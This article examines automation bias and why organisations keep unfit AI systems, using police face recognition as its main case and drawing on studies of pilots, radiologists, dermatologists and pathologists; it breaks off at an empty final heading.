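# Human over-reliance on machine judgement and the failure to switch off unfit AI systems

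## What over-reliance and unfitness mean, and how a face search works

In many jobs, software now helps with judgements that people once made alone. It marks suspicious areas on medical scans, alerts pilots to faults and suggests who a stranger in camera footage might be. In most of these settings, a person reads the output before anything happens, and the organisation counts on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. *Over-reliance* means accepting a machine's output more often than its accuracy in that situation justifies. Another problem arises when an organisation keeps running a system after learning that it does not do its job.

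Two decisions matter here, and different people usually make them. The *user*, such as a detective or a radiologist, decides whether to accept one output. The *deployer*, the organisation that runs the system and has the power to stop using it, decides whether to keep it. The *developer*, the company or body that builds the system, is often a separate organisation. A detective can reject a bad match but have no say in whether the force renews its contract, and the official who signs the contract may never have seen a match. So we can learn little about one decision from evidence about the other. An experiment in which students obey a faulty alarm does not explain why a company leaves one running for years, and a company may well keep a poor system that all its staff have learned to ignore.

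The decisions are connected in one way. Deployers often defend an imperfect system by saying that a human checks its outputs. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide for the public, describes the check by a trained officer as a safeguard that makes arresting the wrong person far less likely. If users over-rely on the system, their checks catch fewer of its errors, and the deployer has much less reason to tolerate those errors.

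### Justified reliance and over-reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary information or one's own judgement. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake it can produce. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. They make a *commission error* when they act on a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite what that information shows. A detective makes this error by pursuing the top match from a face search even though the man has a good alibi. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, also attributes both errors to automation bias when decision aids are imperfect.

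People can make such errors and still do better with the machine than without it. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others, and the students knew that it could fail and that their gauges could not. Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 among students without it, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, because the aid helped them so much with the 88 events it handled properly.

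How this balance comes out depends on how often the aid fails. On Skitka's averages, the aid was worth about 13 extra correct responses per 100 events that it handled well and cost about 52 per 100 events that it handled badly. If people went on behaving in the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would vanish once roughly one event in five went wrong. (That is arithmetic on the averages, and people might of course become more careful with a worse aid.)

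*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, uses a stricter definition, under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Experimenters can score this easily because they know the answers, but it is too strict a standard for criticising users. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, the user alone would be right in 80, and the user has no way to identify the tool's five wrong outputs. A user who accepts every output will be wrong five times and could not have done better. If the same tool is right in only 60 cases out of 100 on blurred pictures, while the user is still right in 80, accepting every output is over-reliance. Even when the tool is right in 95 cases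 out of 100, accepting its output without checking an alibi is over-reliance if the check takes five minutes and might keep an innocent person out of jail.

Raees and Papangelis also distinguish reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers commonly measure by asking people, whereas reliance is a behaviour. The two diverged in Skitka's study, where students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

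*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a way to measure how people rely on machine advice. A participant answers alone, sees the machine's advice and then answers again. Changing a correct answer to follow wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice counts as incorrect self-reliance. When the first answer and the advice agree, the method can't show whether the participant relied on the machine. It is also hard to apply outside the laboratory. A detective who runs a face search, for example, doesn't know who the person in the picture is and so has no first answer to change.

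### Unfit systems and the responses open to a deployer

A system is *unfit for purpose* if evidence shows that it fails at its stated task. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot known shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* that between 2012 and 2020, false matches led staff to confront customers, expel some of them and search an eleven-year-old girl. A system that does well in tests can also be unfit if its deployer uses it outside the conditions of those tests. Published accuracy figures for face recognition come mostly from fairly good photographs, but the picture that led police to wrongly arrest Christopher Gatlin was a grainy shot of a hooded and partly hidden face.

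A system that does its task in suitable conditions may still make errors that the law or the deployer's own rules do not allow. The National Physical Laboratory, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), tested the software behind the UK's national police face search. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate 0.04 per cent of the time when the picture showed a White person and 5.5 per cent of the time when it showed a Black person. British police have a duty to treat people equally, so a gap like this could make a system unfit even where its average error rate is low. The courts decide whether a particular gap breaks the law. On this account, software is fit or unfit for a particular use, so the same algorithm may be fit for unlocking phones but not for identifying a stranger under a street lamp.

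A deployer that learns of a fault can respond in several ways. *Withdrawal*, which some studies call abandonment, is a decision to stop using the system. A developer can also withdraw a product it offers. A *pause* is a temporary stop with a stated or implied intention to resume. *Repair* means changing the system, or the rules for its use, while keeping it in service. For example, after researchers showed that Microsoft's software for telling men from women did much worse on Black women than on white men, Microsoft rebalanced the training data, and performance on Black women improved sharply. A *restriction* keeps the system for some uses only, as Maryland has done by limiting police face recognition to specific serious crimes. The deployer can also change nothing. A ban, such as the five-year one that US regulators later imposed on Rite Aid, is somebody else's decision, so it is poor evidence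 of what deployers do voluntarily.

Organisations leave faulty systems as they are for different reasons, and not all of them are apathy. *Institutional apathy*, in the narrow sense used here, means that an organisation has evidence of a fault and makes no decision about it. An organisation that does not know of the fault is not apathetic. For example, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias in the police software only the week before, despite regular engagement with the Home Office and the police, so it could hardly have acted sooner.

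An organisation is also not being apathetic when it weighs a known fault against a benefit and decides to keep the system, even if that decision is badly wrong. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that British police forces did something like this when they pressed to use a system despite its known bias, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

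Apathy in the narrow sense is hard to prove because it requires a record of when the evidence reached somebody with the power to act, and some sign that nobody then made a decision. A deployer that never checks for faults may have no evidence of one, and so falls outside the definition, even though it is responsible for its own ignorance. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid failed to test the accuracy of its system before or after deployment, and found that the company had no procedure for tracking false alerts.

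### The steps of a face search

A police face search compares one picture with a whole collection, whereas unlocking a phone compares the face in front of the camera only with the owner's stored image. Most of the difficulties specific to police face searches come from this difference.

The search begins with a *probe image*, the picture of an unknown person. In Britain, according to *Police use of facial recognition*, it may come from a street camera, phone, dashcam, doorbell or social media, and investigators send it to a colleague trained in such searches. The software locates the face, aligns it and uses a neural network to convert it into a *template*, a list of numbers that represents the face. The Federation of American Scientists explains that developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its parameters (typically tens of millions) so that two pictures of the same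 person come out as similar and pictures of different people as dissimilar. Ideally this holds even when the light, the angle or the person's age has changed.

The software then compares the probe's template with the templates of the stored faces, known as the *gallery*, and computes a *similarity score* for each pair. The score is not a probability, so a detective who reads 0.9 as 90 per cent certainty is mistaken. Each algorithm also has its own scale. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother (2026), a specialist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 scored the pair at 6,803.72 and one from 2025 scored it at 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 scored it at 0.562, which was a failed match on that algorithm's scale.

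The deployer's settings determine what the user sees next. The software can return a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight or 200, however low their scores. Alternatively, the deployer can set a *threshold*, a score below which the system returns no match. Either way, the faces returned form the *candidate list*. A *false positive* is an output that flags the wrong person or thing. Grother points out that when the list has a fixed length and the wanted person is not in the gallery, everybody on the list is the wrong person, so the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100 per cent.

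*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a method for detecting this situation. Galleries often hold several pictures of the same person, and the method uses where the top candidate's other pictures rank. If the top candidate is the person in the probe image, the other pictures should also rank high, whereas a chance resemblance may hold for only one photograph. A classifier trained on these ranks gave useful estimates with four matching algorithms, including on blurred and low-resolution probes.

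A face search ends with human review. In the British procedure, a trained operator decides whether any candidate matches, and an investigating officer then repeats the comparison and considers the rest of the evidence. Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard, and Grother rates algorithms far above people at it. Grother lists only a few tasks where people may do better: recognising those they know well, telling twins or siblings apart, and ruling somebody out because of a small feature that appears in only one picture. The Federation of American Scientists points out that algorithms also tend to err on difficult pairs that people get wrong. Reviewers are therefore least reliable where the software most needs correcting.

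### Why a large gallery produces wrong candidates

Suppose, purely for illustration, that at some threshold an algorithm wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons. That sounds negligible. But Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, as Wilding and Boffey report, and a search of all of them produces on average

19,000,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 1.9

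wrong candidates, even when the culprit is not in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory calls this average, for searches where the person is absent, the *selectivity* of the system. If the comparisons were independent of one another, the chance of at least one wrong candidate in such a search would be 1 − e^(−1.9), or about 85 per cent. With a gallery of 180,000 pictures, about the size that the laboratory used in its test, the same algorithm at the same threshold would produce 0.018 wrong candidates on average, and fewer than two such searches in a hundred would return anybody. A deployer who had seen only the small test would expect an almost clean system.

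The rate of one in 10 million is invented but not unrealistic. At one of the laboratory's settings, 2.7 per cent of searches for absent people returned a wrong candidate, or roughly one false match per seven million comparisons. NIST compared galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people and also found that wrong people tend to score higher in the larger gallery, because it contains more people who resemble the person in the probe.

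The calculation treats comparisons as independent, but in a real search several photographs of one lookalike may all score above the threshold. The average is still 1.9 wrong pictures per search, because averages add up whether or not the comparisons are independent. However, fewer than 85 per cent of searches go wrong, and those that do return more wrong pictures. The calculation also uses a single false match rate, although rates differ widely between groups. For the best-performing algorithm in NIST's tests as of March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists gives a rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

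The size of the gallery also affects how likely a match is to be correct. If, at the same invented rate, the culprit is in the gallery in half of 100 searches and the software finds him in 95 per cent of those cases, the lists will contain 47 or 48 right people and about 190 wrong ones. A candidate picked at random will then be the culprit about one time in five. A detective who has heard that the software is 95 per cent accurate, and so treats every candidate as 95 per cent likely to be the culprit, over-relies on it by a wide margin.

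### What the threshold trades away

Raising the threshold removes wrong candidates, but it also removes the right person if their picture scores below it. The National Physical Laboratory measured both effects with 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Person in the gallery: search misses them | Person not in the gallery: search returns a wrong candidate |
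|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The effect of lowering the threshold depends on where it starts. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 finds the right person in another 5.5 per cent of searches and adds false positives in only 0.2 per cent. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds the right person in another 0.3 per cent and adds false positives in 19.5 per cent. Somebody has to decide how many missed culprits to accept in order to keep one innocent person off a list, which is why Grother describes the threshold as a way for the system's owner to carry out a policy.

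The 0.0 per cent in the top row means only that none of 3,914 searches went wrong. Those searches used mostly good photographs of volunteers and a gallery about a hundredth the size of the national one. Poor pictures can make both misses and false matches more frequent. Grother shows both rising as the face turns away from the camera, and very small images producing high scores for images of different people. A threshold that works on clear photographs may therefore fail on the footage detectives have.

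Deployers do not always choose the threshold with care. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default setting of 80 per cent, the software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots of other people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 per cent for uses such as law enforcement. A threshold also constrains users only if they cannot change it. Grother gives the example of a search with Clearview AI software in which a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user may then lower the threshold to 42, and two leads appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

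## Theories of why people defer and why organisations keep a failing system

A detective who lowers the software's threshold until two leads appear may trust the software too much, be overloaded, or be sensibly saving time on a case that will probably go nowhere. Each explanation comes from a different theory, and the theories disagree about what would make the detective check more carefully. Other theories try to explain why the employer keeps the software after it has gone wrong.

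### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, blamed the job that engineers leave for people to do. In industrial plants and cockpits, engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. But experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has watched a reliable machine for years may be no better than a beginner when it fails and the work is hardest.

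Bainbridge also described a problem that better attention would not solve. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. An officer who reviews a candidate list is in a similar position, since the software compares unfamiliar faces better than the officer does. The vigilance problem matters less here, because somebody has to make a decision about each list.

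If Bainbridge is right, people should catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and staff who used to do the work by hand should catch more than recruits who have only supervised the machine. Telling people to be careful should achieve little. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. The theory does not imply that operators always defer. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators turned off the automatic control at night and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there to stop them.

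### Trust and attention

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers cause by ignoring how rare the hazard is. If a hazard is present in one case in 1,000, and an alarm detects it 99 per cent of the time but also goes off in 1 per cent of the other cases, about ten of every eleven alarms are false, and users soon learn to ignore them. They also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people left supervising it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so on this view the deployer bears some of the responsibility for a user's mistake. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, also treated neglect and over-reliance as parts of one problem.

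*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that somebody or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much tend to over-rely on it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Too little trust tends to make people reject useful machines, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

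Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be misplaced in particular cases, so Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how far trust changes when the machine's ability changes, and *specificity*, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the machine. A detective could have an accurate idea of how well face recognition works overall and still trust it equally on a passport photograph and on a blurred frame from a street camera. This theory predicts that users will rely on a tool more appropriately if they learn when it fails, and that a single overall accuracy figure will help them much less. Lee and See also hold that reliance depends on more than trust, because people who trust a machine may lack the time to engage it or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

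In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices. A radiologist who knows how often the software misses tumours might still overlook one it missed, because a phone is ringing and 40 more scans are waiting. If so, reducing the workload should help even if trust in the software stays the same, while teaching overloaded people its error rate should do little.

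The software's output may be too narrow. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology scenarios, each containing a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when told to report everything significant, but in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model, when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule. A complacent reader whose attention follows the software's output may then miss the same finding.

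### When skipping the check is rational

Economists and computer scientists have proposed that over-reliance may be a sensible choice for the user, given who bears the consequences of mistakes. This explanation reflects worse on employers than the theories above, which all treat over-reliance as a failure in the user or the job.

Suppose that checking an output takes 10 minutes, that the output is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and that an error costs the user 100 minutes of extra work. Without a check, the user's expected loss is

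0.02 × 100 = 2 minutes

per output. Even a perfect check would cost 10 minutes to save 2, so skipping it leaves the user 8 minutes better off on average. The error rate would have to exceed 10 per cent before checking paid.

Now count the person whom the error harms. If a false positive puts an innocent man in a cell for 16 hours, or 960 minutes, the expected loss per unchecked output is

0.02 × (100 + 960) = 21.2 minutes,

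and a 10-minute check is well worth making. On these figures checking pays once the outsider loses more than 400 minutes, even if a minute in a cell counts for no more than a minute at a desk. The check has to work, however. One that catches fewer than about 47 per cent of the errors costs more than it saves even on the full account. This matters for face searches, where a second look at two similar faces may catch little and a call to confirm an alibi may catch a great deal.

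Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for choosing between the machine's answer and one's own. A rational person accepts the machine's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β),

where P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that each is right, λ is the effort of solving the task alone, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If effort costs 10 and the reward and penalty add up to 100, the last term is 0.10. Somebody who would be right 90 per cent of the time then does as well, or better, by accepting answers from a tool that is right only 80 per cent of the time. That is over-reliance, but the user has made no mistake about the tool. The gap shrinks as the stakes rise, and it disappears only if effort costs nothing.

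In practice people can check for one minute or for 20. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice by treating checking as a search, in which an error that is present takes κ minutes to find on average. Let q be the error rate, R the time needed to repair an error once found, and c the cost of an error that slips through. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly q/κ and saves c − R when it does, so checking is worth starting only if

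q > κ / (c − R).

In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, which gives a break-even error rate of about 0.85 per cent. If the user bears only 100 of those 600 minutes, the break-even rate rises to 5.6 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a user who counts the whole loss therefore checks for about four minutes, while a user who counts only their own 100 minutes does not check at all.

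In the model, a rational user who knows the error rate checks less as the tool improves, and the share of errors that slip through stays at the break-even rate until the tool is good enough to need no checking. So a deployer that buys more accurate software may get faster work but just as many mistakes. Making outputs easier to check does reduce mistakes in the model. Overrating the tool wastes more time than underrating it. With Lijo's figures, and a tool that errs more than about 8.5 per cent of the time, a user who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is appears to save 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A user who underrates it tenfold loses about 7 minutes.

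*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how a worker's interests can conflict with the institution's. In its illustrative example, a worker does a task correctly 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. If the worker is of middling speed and bad at spotting the AI's errors, handing over the task without checking saves effort and so raises the worker's payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 in the model's units, but it lowers the institution's from 6.75 to 4.9. In the model, a worker's best choice is usually to delegate everything or nothing, so a small difference in ability, or a small improvement in the AI, can change that choice from doing the work to passing on the AI's output unread.

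A user who stops checking an AI's answers also loses the means of discovering that stopping was a mistake. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes that users find out whether the AI was right only when they verify its answer, and that unverified use gives them a noisier and more optimistic impression of its accuracy. If a software update makes a tool worse, users who no longer check may be the last to notice. It also takes many checks to justify stopping. Lijo calculates that a user needs 352 checked outputs in a row without an error to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent.

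### Why organisations continue

Some machines, such as the controls of an aircraft in flight, are dangerous to turn off. Bainbridge advised that a process that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut down automatically when it fails. A police force could stop running face searches immediately without causing an accident, so it must have other reasons for continuing.

People may keep a failing system to defend their own decision to adopt it. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested this kind of self-defence in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played executives dividing research money between two company divisions. After one division had been chosen for funding, they learned how it had performed and allocated more money. Students gave the chosen division the most when it had done badly and they had picked it themselves. Staw explained this *escalation of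 commitment* as self-justification, because stopping would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. On this theory, an official who bought a face search system will be slower to cancel it after a bad test than a successor would be.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its boosters failed. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. When those flights returned safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk and judged the next flight by that new standard. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. They did not think they were breaking rules or rescuing a bad investment, because they no longer saw the damage as a fault. A new manager should therefore make less difference than Staw's theory suggests, because newcomers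 learn the relaxed standard along with the rest of the job.

Blame also affects whether a fault leads an organisation to stop using a system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After a wrongful arrest, a police force can say that its rules required the detective to verify the match. That may well be true, but if the force then records the cause as human error and orders more training, it has no reason to examine the software or the caseload. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Faas and colleagues on how having a human in the loop can legitimise decisions that the responsible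 person did not really control. The paper's own view is that following the formal procedure does not change who is answerable.

Often one organisation has the knowledge needed to stop a system and another has the power to do so. A developer of facial recognition software, for example, has test results but may never see the pictures that detectives submit, while the police force using it receives complaints but may be unable to inspect the software. Each can also blame the other with some justification, as Amazon did after the Rekognition test by citing the threshold in its documentation. If divided responsibility is the main cause, faults should last longer where separate organisations build, run and use a system than where one organisation does all three.

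### Costs that the deployer does not see

The reasoning about checks also applies to withdrawing a system. Suppose that a police force gets 50 useful leads a year from a face search system, that each lead saves 20 hours of detective work, and that the system takes 200 hours a year to run. The searches also lead officers to pursue ten innocent people, which takes up 10 police hours and 300 hours of each person's life. Only two of the ten complain or otherwise leave a record of what happened to them.

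| What the force counts | Net benefit, hours per year |
|---|---|
| Its own savings and costs | 1,000 − 200 − 100 = 700 |
| Also the harm to the two people on record | 700 − 600 = 100 |
| Also the harm to the other eight | 100 − 2,400 = −2,300 |

A police force that cares only about its own hours keeps the system, and so does one that gives innocent people's time equal weight but relies on its records. Better motives would not change that decision, but following up everyone officers approached after a search would.

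The losses from withdrawing a system are easier to see than the harms from keeping it. If a police force stops using face search, detectives will notice that they no longer get a list of candidates, and they can name the unsolved cases where one might have helped. But a man whom officers questioned for an hour and let go may never learn that a face search was the reason. A deployer could therefore overvalue a system without anyone acting in bad faith.

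Unseen harm to outsiders can also lead an organisation to drop a useful system. A police force that counts only detective hours undervalues a lead that stops a violent man, because victims of crime are outsiders too. A hospital that switches off a tool for detecting infections may hear daily from nurses who are glad to be rid of the alarms, and never identify the patient whom an alarm would have saved. A lawsuit or newspaper investigation can suddenly make such harm visible. The general prediction is that deployers drop systems readily when the errors burden their own staff, but slowly when they burden outsiders, until publicity or a court makes the deployer bear the consequences.

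### Telling apathy from a trade-off

Outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation has weighed a fault and accepted it or has never discussed it. Internal records can often reveal which of these happened, or whether one of the other explanations for keeping a failing system applies.

| Explanation | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody measured the errors or received a report of them | A dated report that reached somebody with the power to stop |
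| Apathy | Such a report, followed by no decision | A reasoned decision, even a bad one |
| Deliberate trade-off | Estimates of harm and benefit, and an error rate at which use would end | The same choice however the estimates change |
| Escalation of commitment | The people who chose the system defend it and spend more after bad news | Successors with no stake in the choice keep it just as often |
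| Normalisation of deviance | The tolerated error rate creeps up after incidents that end harmlessly | A fixed limit that the deployer enforces |
| Divided responsibility | Each organisation refers the fault to another | One body had both the evidence and the power, and still did nothing |

A cost-benefit analysis is evidence of a trade-off if the deployer wrote it before deciding, but one written the week after a journalist called may be an excuse. Missing minutes don't prove that nobody weighed the costs and benefits, since managers settle many things in conversation. The organisation's response to new facts is better evidence. An organisation that is really weighing costs against benefits should at least reconsider its decision if a test shows that the error rate is three times what it believed, or if a more accurate product becomes available at the same price.

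The British police forces that lobbied to keep a biased face search had clearly made a deliberate choice, but they may have weighed its benefits without estimating the harm to the people it wrongly listed.

### Can the theories be wrong?

These theories may be able to explain any outcome. For example, too much trust can explain why a user accepts a wrong output, and distrust can explain why a user rejects a correct one. Escalating commitment or normalisation of the fault can explain why an organisation keeps a faulty system, and visible costs can explain why it withdraws one. A theory that fits every outcome cannot predict which one will occur. The cost model is open to the same objection, because anyone can choose, after the event, a level of effort and a set of stakes that make the observed choice rational.

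Lijo gives an example of how hard it can be to tell afterwards why people deferred. In an experiment with management consultants, those who used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged its reliability accurately but had little reason to check its answers, because being wrong in an experiment mattered little to them. Researchers cannot tell which from the published data, but they could find out by varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate.

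Researchers can test these theories by measuring trust, workload and costs before the outcome and then changing one of them. Raising the user's own penalty for errors should increase checking if the cost model is right. It should do much less if people defer because they have too many tasks or have spent hours watching a screen on which nothing happens. Telling users when the tool fails should help most if they defer because their trust is miscalibrated. There is some evidence that incentives matter. When Holstein and colleagues paid people a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves, the share of AI suggestions accepted fell from about half to 13 or 20 per cent, depending on the scheme, although accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. Lijo's test of the cost model used an AI reviewer in place of people. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose,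 but close to the break-even point it switched between checking everything and checking nothing.

The theory that people defer to save time and effort is less convincing where checking takes little of either. Skitka's students could read gauges that they knew to be reliable, but still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. A defender of the theory can reply that even a glance takes time and effort away from other waiting tasks. But this reply makes the theory hard to distinguish from the attention theory, unless somebody separately measures how much time and effort a glance takes.

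Tests on organisations are harder, since no researcher can assign failing software to police forces at random. Staw assigned responsibility at random, but to students spending imaginary money. The next best test compares organisations that learned of the same fault in a system at the same time. Escalation is a poor explanation if those with a new chief stop using the system no sooner than those whose chief bought it. The argument that organisations keep failing tools because they don't see the burden on outsiders is wrong if hospitals and police forces drop those tools as fast as tools that burden their own staff. Normalisation of deviance is the hardest to test, because researchers usually find it by working backwards from a disaster. A fair test would also need records from organisations that tolerated similar faults and never had an accident, but those organisations seldom face an inquiry.

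## Experiments in which the machine is wrong

Staff who use a tool in real work seldom learn which of its outputs were wrong, so the errors they accepted are hard to count. In experiments, researchers choose cases with known answers and usually decide in advance where the machine will err. Participants then judge the cases with the machine's help, and the researchers count how often participants accept its mistakes.

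Counting how often people agree with wrong advice is not enough to measure automation bias, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with radiology residents, included such mistakes because it scored every response that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Some researchers therefore have a second group do the task without the machine. Others compare each person's answers before and after the advice. In medicine, a change from a correct answer to a wrong one because of wrong advice is called an accepted *negative consultation*. A weaker method compares how people did when the advice was wrong with how they did when it was right. The difference overstates the harm, because it also includes the help people got from the right advice.

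### Simulated flights

Students in the flight experiment from Skitka's NASA report differed widely in how often they followed the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to follow more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment as a journal article in 1999.

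Relying on the aid does not seem to have freed the students for other work. They were no better than the unaided group at the main task, keeping the aircraft on a moving target, and found the session just as difficult. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew alone or in pairs, and on average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals, even though both members had the job of monitoring the instruments.

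Professional pilots also obeyed false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Yet the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

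### Mammograms, moles and tumour cells

In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

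The radiologists never rated these mammograms without a suggestion, so nobody knows how much of that 60-point drop comes from right suggestions raising accuracy, though people often quote all of it as the damage done by bad advice. Suppose that inexperienced readers would have been right 65 per cent of the time alone. Wrong advice would then have lowered their accuracy by 45 points, and right advice would have raised it by 15. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, they would have been right about 62 per cent of the time overall, slightly less often than with no AI.

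In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists, to sort pictures of skin growths into seven diagnoses. The participants diagnosed each picture first alone and then with some form of support. When they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent. Their accuracy did not improve when they saw only the probability that the growth was malignant, or a set of similar pictures with known diagnoses.

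The researchers then sabotaged the AI by moving its highest probability to a random wrong diagnosis wherever it had favoured the correct one. Among the 155 people tested, there was a median gain of 9.5 per cent with the ordinary AI and a median loss of 6.3 per cent with the faulty one. Groups at every level of experience did worse with the faulty AI than they had alone. A random wrong diagnosis may be easier to spot than a real error, which is more likely to fit the picture.

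A pathology experiment avoided this difficulty by using a working AI and its own mistakes. Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to give a reliable result. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this share in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with the AI's estimates shown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

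Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7 per cent, an expert switched from a correct estimate to an incorrect one in agreement with the AI. In 29 others, correct advice moved an expert from an incorrect estimate to a correct one. The AI's advice therefore spoiled slightly more judgements than it corrected, but on average it brought the estimates closer to the truth. Without a time limit, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

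Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who puts a sample at 26 per cent one week may well put it at 24 per cent two weeks later, and no group made both estimates without help. The 7 per cent figure is also a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. It therefore does not measure how often a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one. The same caution applies to the range of 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found across several medical fields.

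### Faces and aircraft

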